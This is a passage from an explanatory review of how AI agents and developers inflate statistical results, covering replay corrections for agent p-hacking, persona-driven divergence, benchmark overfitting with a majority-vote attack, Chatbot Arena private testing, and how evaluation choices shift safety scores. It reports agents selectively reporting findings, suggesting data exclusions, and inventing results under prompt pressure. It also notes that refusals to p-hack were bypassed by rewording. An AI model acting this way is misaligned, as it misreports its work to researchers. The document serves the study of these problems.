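Gunsilius and colleagues also tried the method on a famous 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, which compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding in the data, and it reported that the rise had added about three workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). It chose this analysis again in 12.6% of the replays on favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, which gives a λ of 1.72 and a corrected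 p-value of 0.043. Allowing for the limited number of replays, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052.

The replays also show that the selection happened in the choice of how to measure employment. The agents chose each measure at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it did not. One measure remained a common choice even when another would have given a smaller p-value, so significance was not the only influence on their choices.

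The subsamples have to look like real data. The usual bootstrap method draws some participants more than once, and an agent might notice the duplicates and change its behaviour. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation didn't match the data and spent time trying to explain the difference, so the researchers began editing the documentation too.

With 640 replays for each reported result, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate in the simulated trial from 98% to 5.1%. On the real data, with 240 replays, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%. The correction also reduces power. When the researchers made the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test of employment chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the agent's corrected result was significant 49.5% of the time. For a rise of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.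 Running 640 replays would cost about $1,100 at the price Miao and colleagues paid per run, though they used a different task and model.

The method works only if the agent chooses the original analysis often enough that a researcher can measure the rate. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, no replay chose it again, and the researchers treated those results as not significant. The method also assumes that the agent describes its own work accurately, that its p-value would be valid if the analysis had been fixed in advance, and that the sampled units are independent, which rules out time series.

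A more troublesome assumption is that the agent selects the same way on a small sample as on the full data. The agent might notice a modest effect on some other outcome among 2,000 participants but miss it among 200. More replays would not reveal this difference.

The correction also covers only the agent's choices. If a researcher dislikes a result and rewords the request, replays will not reproduce that selection. Researchers could avoid the problem by specifying the whole analysis in the instructions, or by letting the agent explore half the data and testing its idea on the other half. Gunsilius and colleagues object that both options give up some of the flexibility that makes agents useful. But both are simpler and take less computation than hundreds of replays, so the replay method seems most useful when an agent has already explored all the data.

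### The agents' own corrections

The agents often noticed that they had run many tests. In the simulated trial, GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple comparisons, and GPT-6-Luna corrected 58%. But no agent gave the corrected p-value as its main result. The corrected figure appeared in the opening of the written report for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent. The three agents with the highest correction rates counted a median of 312 to 378 tests. Applying a Bonferroni correction for 312 tests to the main results would probably have removed most of the false findings, because it requires a p-value below 0.00016.

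Moving the corrected figure into the headline would not have given a guarantee, however, because the agents counted the wrong tests. On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and applied Holm's method, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When the researchers reran the agent on subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Each count covered only the analyses tried in that run, but the agent would have tried different ones on other data. In at least a quarter of the reruns, it chose an analysis outside the original 26.

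A valid family would have to include every analysis the agent might report, and the replays on the restaurant data produced 129 different ones. The agent's list had only 38, so correcting for it would not guarantee the error rate. Even so, a Bonferroni correction for 38 analyses raises the p-value from 0.027 to 1. The replay method gave a corrected p-value of 0.053, because it adjusts only for how strongly the agent's choice depended on the result.

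Even correcting for a complete family of tests protects readers only on average across the analyses an agent might report. If the agent rarely reports a particular analysis, and does so almost only when it is significant, its p-value may need to be multiplied by more than the number of tests in the family. In that case, a Bonferroni correction would be too weak. The same correction is too strict for an analysis the agent would have reported whatever the result.

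### Opposing personas

Miao and colleagues studied whether an agent's stated beliefs affect what it finds. They chose four disputed questions, about immigration and support for welfare; coffee and health; social media and teenagers' mental health; and gut bacteria and body weight. For each, they wrote two opposing personas. One was a scientist who wanted tougher immigration laws and believed that immigration undermines support for redistribution. They paired every persona with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and never asked for a particular result.

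Each run had ten rounds. In each round, the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten models and could see the earlier results. At the end, it chose one of the 100 models to report. The researchers ran each persona 20 times per question.

The immigration analyses used the same survey data as the human teams in the many-analyst project described earlier. For each one-point rise in the immigrant share, the opposing personas' estimates of the change in welfare support differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points, or 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relation with welfare support. A gap of 0.8 points remained, so opposing beliefs can produce opposing results from noise alone.

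According to the logs, the two personas got nearly identical results on all four questions in the first round. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds, and the final choice of a model widened the gap. For instance, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent found almost the same negative relation between immigration and support for welfare. The first took it as evidence, while the second attributed it to other differences between countries and added controls for them.

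Either response could be reasonable, so a reviewer who reads one report at a time is unlikely to detect the pattern. A different model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the 160 final analyses and found no major error in 137 of them (86%). In a sample of 40, a majority of the human reviewers passed 31 (78%), although they agreed with one another only modestly. Both kinds of reviewer saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99, so they could not judge how the agent had selected it.

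The design encouraged the agents to diverge by telling them to vary their methods widely and reminding them at the start of every round to recall their perspective. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts and reproduced the gap with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. But when asked for something compelling, GPT-6-Luna reported significant effects in 98% of the useless trials.

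### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value (for "multiverse"), to show how unusual a result is among the analyses that somebody could have run on the same data. They collect many analyses that pass review and find the share with a result at or below the reported one, and the share with a result at or above it. The m-value is twice the smaller share:

m = 2 × min(share at or below, share at or above)

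The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis, which is the reverse of an ordinary p-value.

| Measure | Held fixed | Varied | Meaning of a small value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary p-value | The analysis | The data | The result would be rare if there were no effect and the researcher had fixed the analysis in advance |
| Replay-corrected p-value | The agent and its instructions | The data, and with them the agent's choice | The result would be rare even among the cases where the agent chooses this analysis |
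| m-value | The data | The analysis | Few of the collected analyses give a result this extreme |

For the immigration question, agents with positive, negative and neutral personas produced 4,392 analyses for about $100. The middle 95% of their z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a significant finding in either direction. Miao and colleagues also calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If the human analyses were typical of the agents' analyses, about 5% would have m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did.

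They see this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people and agents use different methods, since about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model the agents had not fitted. An analysis can also be unusual because it is better than the others. The m-value also depends on who supplies the collection, and adding a persona with more extreme views could make an extreme result look ordinary.

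As with the red-card teams, agreement among many analyses of one data set does not make a finding true. Nor does an unremarkable m-value rule out selection. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna, writing for a pro-immigration think tank, look for a compelling finding in the immigration data. It reported that support for government help for the unemployed was lower in countries with more immigrants (p = 0.012). The agent had tried the same statistical model on six outcomes and chosen the one with the "clearest negative estimate", even though its client would presumably have preferred a positive one. The m-value was 0.23, well within the normal range, but the replays gave a λ of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030.

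### When agents refuse

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), Samuel Asher and colleagues tested whether coding agents would p-hack. According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), they gave two agents four published political science data sets with null or nearly null results, and varied the framing of the research and the pressure on the agent. Miao and colleagues, summarising this experiment and a similar one, write that hints about the desired direction changed the estimates only modestly, but explicit prompting could make agents inflate them. The agents sometimes refused, but rewording the request could get round this. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) cites research in which agents were steady under normal prompts but less so when a prompt presented trying different models as a valid way to explore the data.

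*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing happening at Meta, where an agent helps staff with A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product. In "a number of sessions", the agent suggested techniques such as removing days with unfavourable results. Users also made requests of this kind, which occasionally worked. One asked whether the treatment was significant in any seven-day period, of which a four-week experiment contains 22. Another asked for a valid reason to remove a date that was keeping the result from being significant.

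Meta's agent cannot miscalculate a p-value, because fixed code produces every number it reports. That does not help if the user chooses which numbers to use. Meta now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or dates, and for exclusions that somebody added after seeing the results. Daley and colleagues show that these problems occur but do not report how often.

Pressure can also change an agent's written verdicts or lead it to invent results. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a prompt that favoured a hypothesis barely changed the estimates from Anthropic's Claude Code but reversed its written verdicts. By contrast, the same kind of prompt lowered the share of positive, significant results from OpenAI's Codex from 15.8% to 5.0%. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested both agents with an instruction to prefer results close to those in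 the original paper. Their overall accuracy held steady or improved, but they now invented results for analyses they had correctly found impossible to complete, partly using numbers from the paper.

In the restaurant study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not select at all, and its λ was almost exactly 1. It declined to lead with the most compelling result because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate ...". It mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its replays, so it might have been repeating a known analysis, but when Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data to check this, λ rose only to 1.01. However, the same model reported significant effects in 74% of the useless job-support trials.

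A test of one agent with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to other cases. Such findings also go out of date. Gunsilius and colleagues cite research by Owen Queen and James Zou in which most published findings about language models weakened or disappeared within 15 months. These are good reasons to measure selection in the analysis at hand, as the replay method does, instead of relying on a model's reputation.

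### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers also use language models to produce data, for example by having a model label thousands of texts before they test a hypothesis about the labels. *Reporting Under Pressure* describes a study by Joachim Baumann and colleagues of 37 such labelling tasks, in which choices such as the wording of the prompt were enough to reverse statistical conclusions. Simulations that use models in place of survey respondents are also sensitive to such choices. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, set up one published simulation in 66 ways, and its correlation with the human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

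Ordinary preregistration gives little protection here, because anyone can privately try prompts on an existing model and then preregister the one that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to a model that has not been released yet. The researcher uses current models to choose the prompts and settings, then preregisters them with the statistical test and precise rules for which future models qualify. They generate the data with the first qualifying model released after that.

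They tested the idea on two questions with known answers, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies. In one task, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and none were. In the other, models read food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time. A setup counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. On the next model released, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed in the first task and 32 of 44 (73%) failed in the second. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered a test, in which 6 of 7 hacks failed on the next model.

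The 53% threshold makes the diary result less impressive. With 100 pairs of days, about 31% of setups would have reached 53% by luck if the models had guessed at random. About 69% of the "hacks" would then have failed on the next model even if no prompt had any effect. The observed failure rate was 73%, though this comparison is rough because the models were not guessing. Thomas and colleagues calculate that significance at the 0.05 level requires 59%, and only two of the 44 hacks reached it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about hacks strong enough to produce a significant result.

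The proposal is still sound for prompts that exploit one model's quirks, because testing on a new model checks them afresh. It is weaker against prompts that bias every model in the same way, and about a quarter of the hacks carried over from one model to another. The wait for a new model is short. A researcher who filed a plan on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next eligible model.

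## How many times can a benchmark be used before its scores mislead?

Preregistering prompts for a future model makes the check fair, because nobody could have fitted the prompts to that model. Developers do something similar when they keep some data out of training, called a held-out test set or holdout, and count how many of those examples the finished model gets right. If nothing about the model depended on the held-out examples, its score is an unbiased estimate of how often it would be right on new examples of the same kind.

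A benchmark is a held-out test that many developers share, often for years. They read one another's scores, copy the changes that seemed to help and test again, so later models are not independent of the test. This is adaptive reuse, and it resembles forking paths because different test questions would have led to different models. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem when a single developer keeps tuning a model's settings against one holdout.

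### Models chosen in advance

Suppose a test has n questions, and call a model's true accuracy the share it would get right on an endless supply of similar ones. For one model chosen without looking at the test, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the score is off by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). For k models, the union bound multiplies this by k:

P(at least one of k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × e^(−2nε²)

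Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 10,000 questions, this margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand models and 3.0 for a million. For k models and n questions, it grows as √((log k)/n), as slowly as the amount by which the best of many scores overstates a model's accuracy.

This formula is cautious, and exact calculations allow far more models. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) did the calculation for ImageNet, a benchmark in which models name the object in a photograph, usually tested on 50,000 images. If developers fixed 257,397 models in advance, each with a true accuracy of 75.6%, there would be a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The formula would allow only about 550 models.

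### The majority-vote attack

These guarantees fail when submissions depend on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on the kind of competition that the company Kaggle runs, where participants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker needs no knowledge of the subject. For a test of yes-or-no questions, the attack has three steps:

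1. Submit k answer sheets filled in at random, and record their scores.
2. Discard every sheet that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the remaining sheets, and submit the result.

Each random sheet scores slightly above or below 50% by luck. A sheet that scored 51% has a 51% chance of being right on any particular test question, so it provides slight evidence about each hidden answer. The majority vote combines this evidence across sheets. The final sheet beats 50% on the test by an amount proportional to √(k/n), but it does no better than chance on new questions.

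With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random sheets, the final sheet should score about 61%. An attacker who submitted the best of the random sheets would score about 52.6%, so combining the sheets raises the score much more than choosing the best one. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to make the score misleading.

Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on a competition with 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 of which determined the public scores. The final submission scored well above chance on those 4,000 but close to 50% on the other 8,000. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places gave no protection, because the attack works even if each score is off by up to 1/√n, or about 1.6 percentage points for n = 4,000.

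The damage can be so large because the union bound has to cover every model the developer could have submitted, not just the ones they did. A test with n questions has n + 1 possible scores, and each score could lead the developer to a different next model, so the k-th submission could be any of up to (n + 1)^(k−1) models, as Mania and colleagues note. The logarithm of that number is about k log n, so the guaranteed margin grows from √((log k)/n) to roughly √((k log n)/n). For 100 submissions to a 10,000-question test, it widens from 2 percentage points to 21.

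This can happen without cheating, as Dwork and colleagues showed by simulating an analyst who follows a common procedure on data that contain only noise. The data had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables, none related to the label the analyst wanted to predict. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data, used the holdout to confirm each correlation, and combined the best 500 into one classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the holdout but 50% on fresh data. The holdout score was too high because the analyst had used the same holdout to choose the variables and to test the classifier.

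### Releasing less information

An organiser could prevent this by collecting new test data for every submission, but that is expensive. Dwork and colleagues propose a cheaper solution, an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the developer and the holdout. The developer can use the training data freely, but gets information about the holdout only as follows:

1. For each model, the algorithm computes the average score on the training data and on the holdout.
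2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, plus some random noise, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, the model has probably overfitted, meaning that it has learned quirks of its training data. The algorithm then returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

A developer whose models don't overfit learns almost nothing about the holdout except that the training score is about right. The noise ensures that no reply from the algorithm depends much on any single held-out example, a property called differential privacy, so the developer can't work out the hidden answers. The number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of the models overfit.

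In the noise experiment, Thresholdout kept the classifier's reported accuracy within about 0.04 of its true accuracy. When the researchers gave 20 of the variables a real relation to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, the researchers used weaker settings than their proof requires. For 1,000 queries, a margin of five percentage points, a 95% guarantee and a budget of 10, their theorem requires about 69 million held-out examples. The experiment suggests that much smaller holdouts can work, but without that guarantee.

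Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, is simpler because it tracks only each participant's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by at least a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, the published score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. This leaves far fewer possible histories for the union bound to cover.

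| How developers choose models | What the test reveals | Growth of the error with k submissions |
|---|---|---|
| All in advance | Every score | √((log k)/n) |
| Using earlier scores | Every score | √(k/n) in the majority-vote attack |
| Using earlier scores | Only clear improvements (the Ladder) | At most ((log kn)/n)^(1/3) |

Because of the cube root in the last row, halving the Ladder's guaranteed error takes about eight times as many questions, compared with four times as many for models chosen in advance.

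The organiser may not know what margin to set. Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets it automatically, by requiring a new submission to beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. This is a significance test at a level of about 0.15, repeated many times without correction for multiple comparisons, and they describe it as a heuristic. It still defeated the majority-vote attack, because the attacker learns only which random sheets set a new record, and only seven or eight in 1,000 would be expected to do so.

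They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was very close to Kaggle's, with a few swaps in the top ten that were not statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does not distort the ranking in such a contest, but not that it would correct the ranking in a contest with serious overfitting.

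Other researchers soon found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, since each account gets its own series of answers. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

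*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), Hardt's follow-up, reports that no efficient algorithm can give even roughly valid answers to more than about n² adaptive queries on n examples, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard. The Ladder avoids this limit because it estimates only the best score so far, which is enough for a competition but doesn't tell a developer how much worse the latest attempt was.

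### Why old benchmarks held up

In theory, the popular benchmarks of the 2010s should have become useless, because developers had tuned models against the same images for almost a decade without Thresholdout or Ladder to protect the test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new tests for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check them. For CIFAR-10, they collected 2,000 images, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original.

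Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. The margin of error was about one point, so chance could not explain the drops.

The ranking of the models barely changed on the new tests, and the later models, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images, lost less than the earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points while one of the oldest methods lost 12.5. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. These results are evidence against overfitting to the old test, the obvious explanation for the lower scores. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they built a test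 from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models' scores returned almost exactly to the old levels.

The argument about later models depends partly on the choice of scale. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the old method's less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%, so the newer model lost more in relative terms. The stable ranking is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the scale. It implies that the old benchmarks ranked models well, even though their scores were a poor guide to how well a model would do on slightly different photographs.

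Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison because Kaggle randomly divides the hidden answers into two parts, which are equally hard apart from chance. Kaggle uses one part for the public scores during the competition and the other only once, for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the public and final rankings in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

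There were exceptions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest with almost 2,000 participants to detect Higgs bosons in simulated data. The team that led the public ranking had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, uses the final rankings as its standard because some submissions had overfitted the public ones.

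Mania and colleagues attribute the good record to the similarity of the models. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas models of the same accuracy that made independent mistakes would have matched on 62%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. If one model gets a lucky score, a similar model will tend to have the same luck, so testing it adds little to the risk of a large error. For the same reason, a Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated.

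With this much similarity, developers could safely test about four times as many models as the standard calculation allows. If the models also made independent mistakes on every image that was not easy for all of them, developers could safely test about 100 million. Both figures apply to models chosen in advance. Similarity also helps when developers choose models based on earlier scores, but the number of possible submissions is then so large that it may exceed even 100 million.

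Another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that developers already behave rather like the Ladder. A developer who checks only whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best, and ignores all other scores, learns no more from the test than the Ladder would reveal. This behavior and similarity can both contribute, and Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine several causes.

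### Benchmarks with several criteria

Most of this evidence comes from tests that produce one score. Benchmarks for language models usually cover several tasks, such as mathematics, reasoning and translation, and different users care about different ones. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that attending only to clear improvements gives less protection in this setting.

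Suppose developers submit three models in turn. The first gets 10% of mathematics questions and 90% of translation questions wrong, the second gets 40% of both wrong, and the third gets 90% of mathematics questions and 10% of translation questions wrong. For a user who weights the tasks equally, the second model is better than the first, with an average error of 40% instead of 50%. For a user who only translates, the third is the best so far. Each submission sets a record for some user, so each produces feedback that could guide the next. If the models were judged only by average error, the third would set no record and produce no feedback, because its average is no better than the first model's.

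Their theorem gives the test size needed to track the best score so far, for every weighting of the criteria, when each submission may depend on earlier feedback. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required size grows as log k, where k is the number of submissions, just as it does when developers choose their models in advance. If the number of criteria is at least some constant times log k, the required size grows as √k. Going from a thousand submissions to a million then requires about 32 times as many questions, whereas logarithmic growth would only double the number. Between these two cases, the increase in test size required by adaptive reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

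The number of questions needed grows as √k, so a test with n questions can support on the order of n² submissions. The same limit applies to answering every adaptive query, so the Ladder loses its advantage. Hiding the scores and naming only the approximate winner for each weighting does not restore that advantage, but limiting the weightings helps. If users can look at only one criterion at a time, the number of questions needed grows this fast only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

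The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't establish how many criteria cause trouble in practice. Allouah and Duchi therefore ran a version of the majority-vote attack on records from four language model benchmarks. They chose two good models with different strengths and built thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigns every question to one of the two models. They submitted the routers, then built a final one by majority vote among those that received good feedback.

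They compared two kinds of feedback. In the first, the benchmark reported a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. In the second, it reported only the overall score, and only when that score set a new record. In each of 250 trials, they randomly divided the questions into a reused test and a fresh one about twice as large. A "false winner" is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused test but not on the fresh one.

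| Benchmark | Criteria | Questions in the reused test | False winners with task scores | False winners with overall records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the fresh questions in any trial, so every first place was false. HELM Lite shows the effect of the feedback most clearly. In an average trial, the benchmark released results for about 13,000 random routers under task-score feedback but almost none under overall-record feedback, which left the attacker with nothing to combine. The overall-record figures are also high on the other three benchmarks, which suggests that announcing every new record, however small, is not safe on a test with several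 hundred or a thousand questions.

Requiring a clear improvement, as the Ladder does, reduced the problem. When a router on HELM Capabilities had to beat every earlier submission by more than half a percentage point under some weighting, the share of false winners fell to 66.8% with task scores and 8.4% with overall records. Larger margins reduced it further, but they can hide real progress. The two researchers also designed a Frontier Ladder, which keeps a submission only if it is clearly better under some permitted weighting, and adds noise to what it releases. It comes close to the best test size that their theorem allows, though they consider simpler and more efficient methods an open problem.

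The attacker made 32,768 submissions to three of the benchmarks and 2,048 to LiveBench, and designed them to extract hidden answers. Developers trying to improve a model do neither. Allouah and Duchi say they have shown that a vulnerability exists, and they leave open how often ordinary development runs into it. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons influenced later models and then check whether the gains persist on new questions. Until then, the good record of ImageNet and Kaggle is weak evidence about benchmarks with many published task scores. That record has not been overturned, though, because similarity between models may still protect these benchmarks.

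### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A benchmark that never reuses its questions can still mislead if developers choose which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, became one of the most influential rankings of language models. A visitor enters any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, and the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes.

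*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that the Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those in a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested 10 between January and March. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena, so they had a stake in the results.

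To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the 17-point gap, but a company that published only the higher score would have ranked higher by luck. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

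These experiments used at most two versions. If a company tested 27 identical copies, each with the same margin of error, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average from random error alone. Singh and colleagues also simulated larger numbers of versions, but they report conflicting results. In their summary of findings, they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but in the main text they report about 50 points from testing 20. The simulated versions differed in true skill, so part of either gain came from finding a better model.

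That part of the gain is real, but it is still unfair to a competitor who can submit only one version. Private testing also misleads users if the company releases a different version from the one that earned the score. The researchers found no guarantee that the two would match.

Private testing also gives companies data, because those that serve their own models receive the prompts visitors send. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received about 30%. In their training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made of similar prompts, but brought little improvement on other tasks. Because visitors ask new questions every day, developers can't memorise the test, but they can still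 train a model to suit the Arena's typical prompts and voters.

They proposed five rules for the Arena:

- publish the score of every model submitted, with no option to withdraw it
- set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time for each company
- remove old models at equal rates, whether or not their weights are public
- choose which models to show by how uncertain their scores are, instead of favouring large companies
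- publish a full list of removed models, since the Arena had listed 47 as retired but had quietly stopped showing 205

The first two rules address selection directly. Publishing every score would show readers how many attempts the best one was chosen from. Under the same assumptions as before, a limit of three versions would reduce the part of the overstatement due to luck from about 21 points to 9.

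When the paper appeared, the Arena's operators replied that a company that chooses to submit fewer models is not being treated unfairly, and that it makes no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that the public cannot try. Neither point removes the bias in the score of a version that a company picked because it did well. The Arena could remove that bias without banning private tests, but it would have to score the released model only on votes cast after the company made its choice.

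## How much do evaluators' own choices change a measured safety result?

Choosing which version's score to publish, as companies did on Chatbot Arena, is only one way to influence a result. An evaluator with a single model to test still has to decide how to test it. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists about thirty such decisions, from the model's version to the rule for discarding odd replies. Suppose someone wants to know how often a model refuses harmful requests. Seven decisions, none with more than three reasonable options, already allow 192 evaluations:

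| Decision | Options | Possible evaluations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A dated version, or whatever the provider currently serves | 2 |
| Prompt wording | Three ways of phrasing the requests | 6 |
| Temperature (how random the replies are) | Zero, or the provider's default | 12 |
| Retries | Count an empty reply as it stands, or ask again | 24 |
| Parsing | Read the whole reply, or only its final answer | 48 |
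| Judge | A search for refusal phrases, or another model | 96 |
| Metric | The average over five attempts, or the worst of the five | 192 |

Many of these overlap, as the 36 analyses of red clothing did, and they cost little to run. Vaccaro points out that experiments on people leave many choices open but cost too much to repeat at will, while ordinary benchmarks cost little but have fixed questions and scoring. Experiments with AI agents leave many choices open and also cost little to repeat.

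To show the effect, Vaccaro tested whether language models have an anchoring bias, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number seen beforehand. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where 0 means no bias and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ran from below 0 to above 1. Some of that range probably reflects real differences between models or questions, which Vaccaro does not separate from the rest. Selective reporting could still mislead readers, because nine models contain 84 sets of three, and a researcher could look for three that agree and present them as a check on robustness.

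### Six models in four arrangements

Most safety benchmarks put questions directly to a model, but many products wrap the model in a scaffold, which is software that divides up tasks, supplies tools or has the model check its own work. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) preregistered a comparison of direct questioning with three scaffolds. Under ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a copy of the model criticises a draft answer. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the answers.

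Gringras put 2,617 questions to the February 2026 versions of six leading models under all four arrangements. The questions came from benchmarks on social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusing the right requests (XSTest and OR-Bench) and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. After Gringras excluded faulty records, such as empty replies and answers from the wrong model, 60,112 scored evaluations remained. About four-fifths were multiple-choice answers, which a program compared with the answer key. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the rest after Gringras had removed signs of which model and scaffold produced each reply.

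Under direct questioning, 75.9% of answers were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had declared negligible beforehand. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

Much of that drop seems to come from the test rather than the models. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, the sub-questions almost never included the answer options. Gringras put the options back for five models on 200 questions. Four recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

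The averages also hide large differences between models. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better.

### Answer format and scoring

Because of the missing options, Gringras compared answer formats directly. Five models answered the same 220 questions both by choosing from a list and in their own words.

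| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
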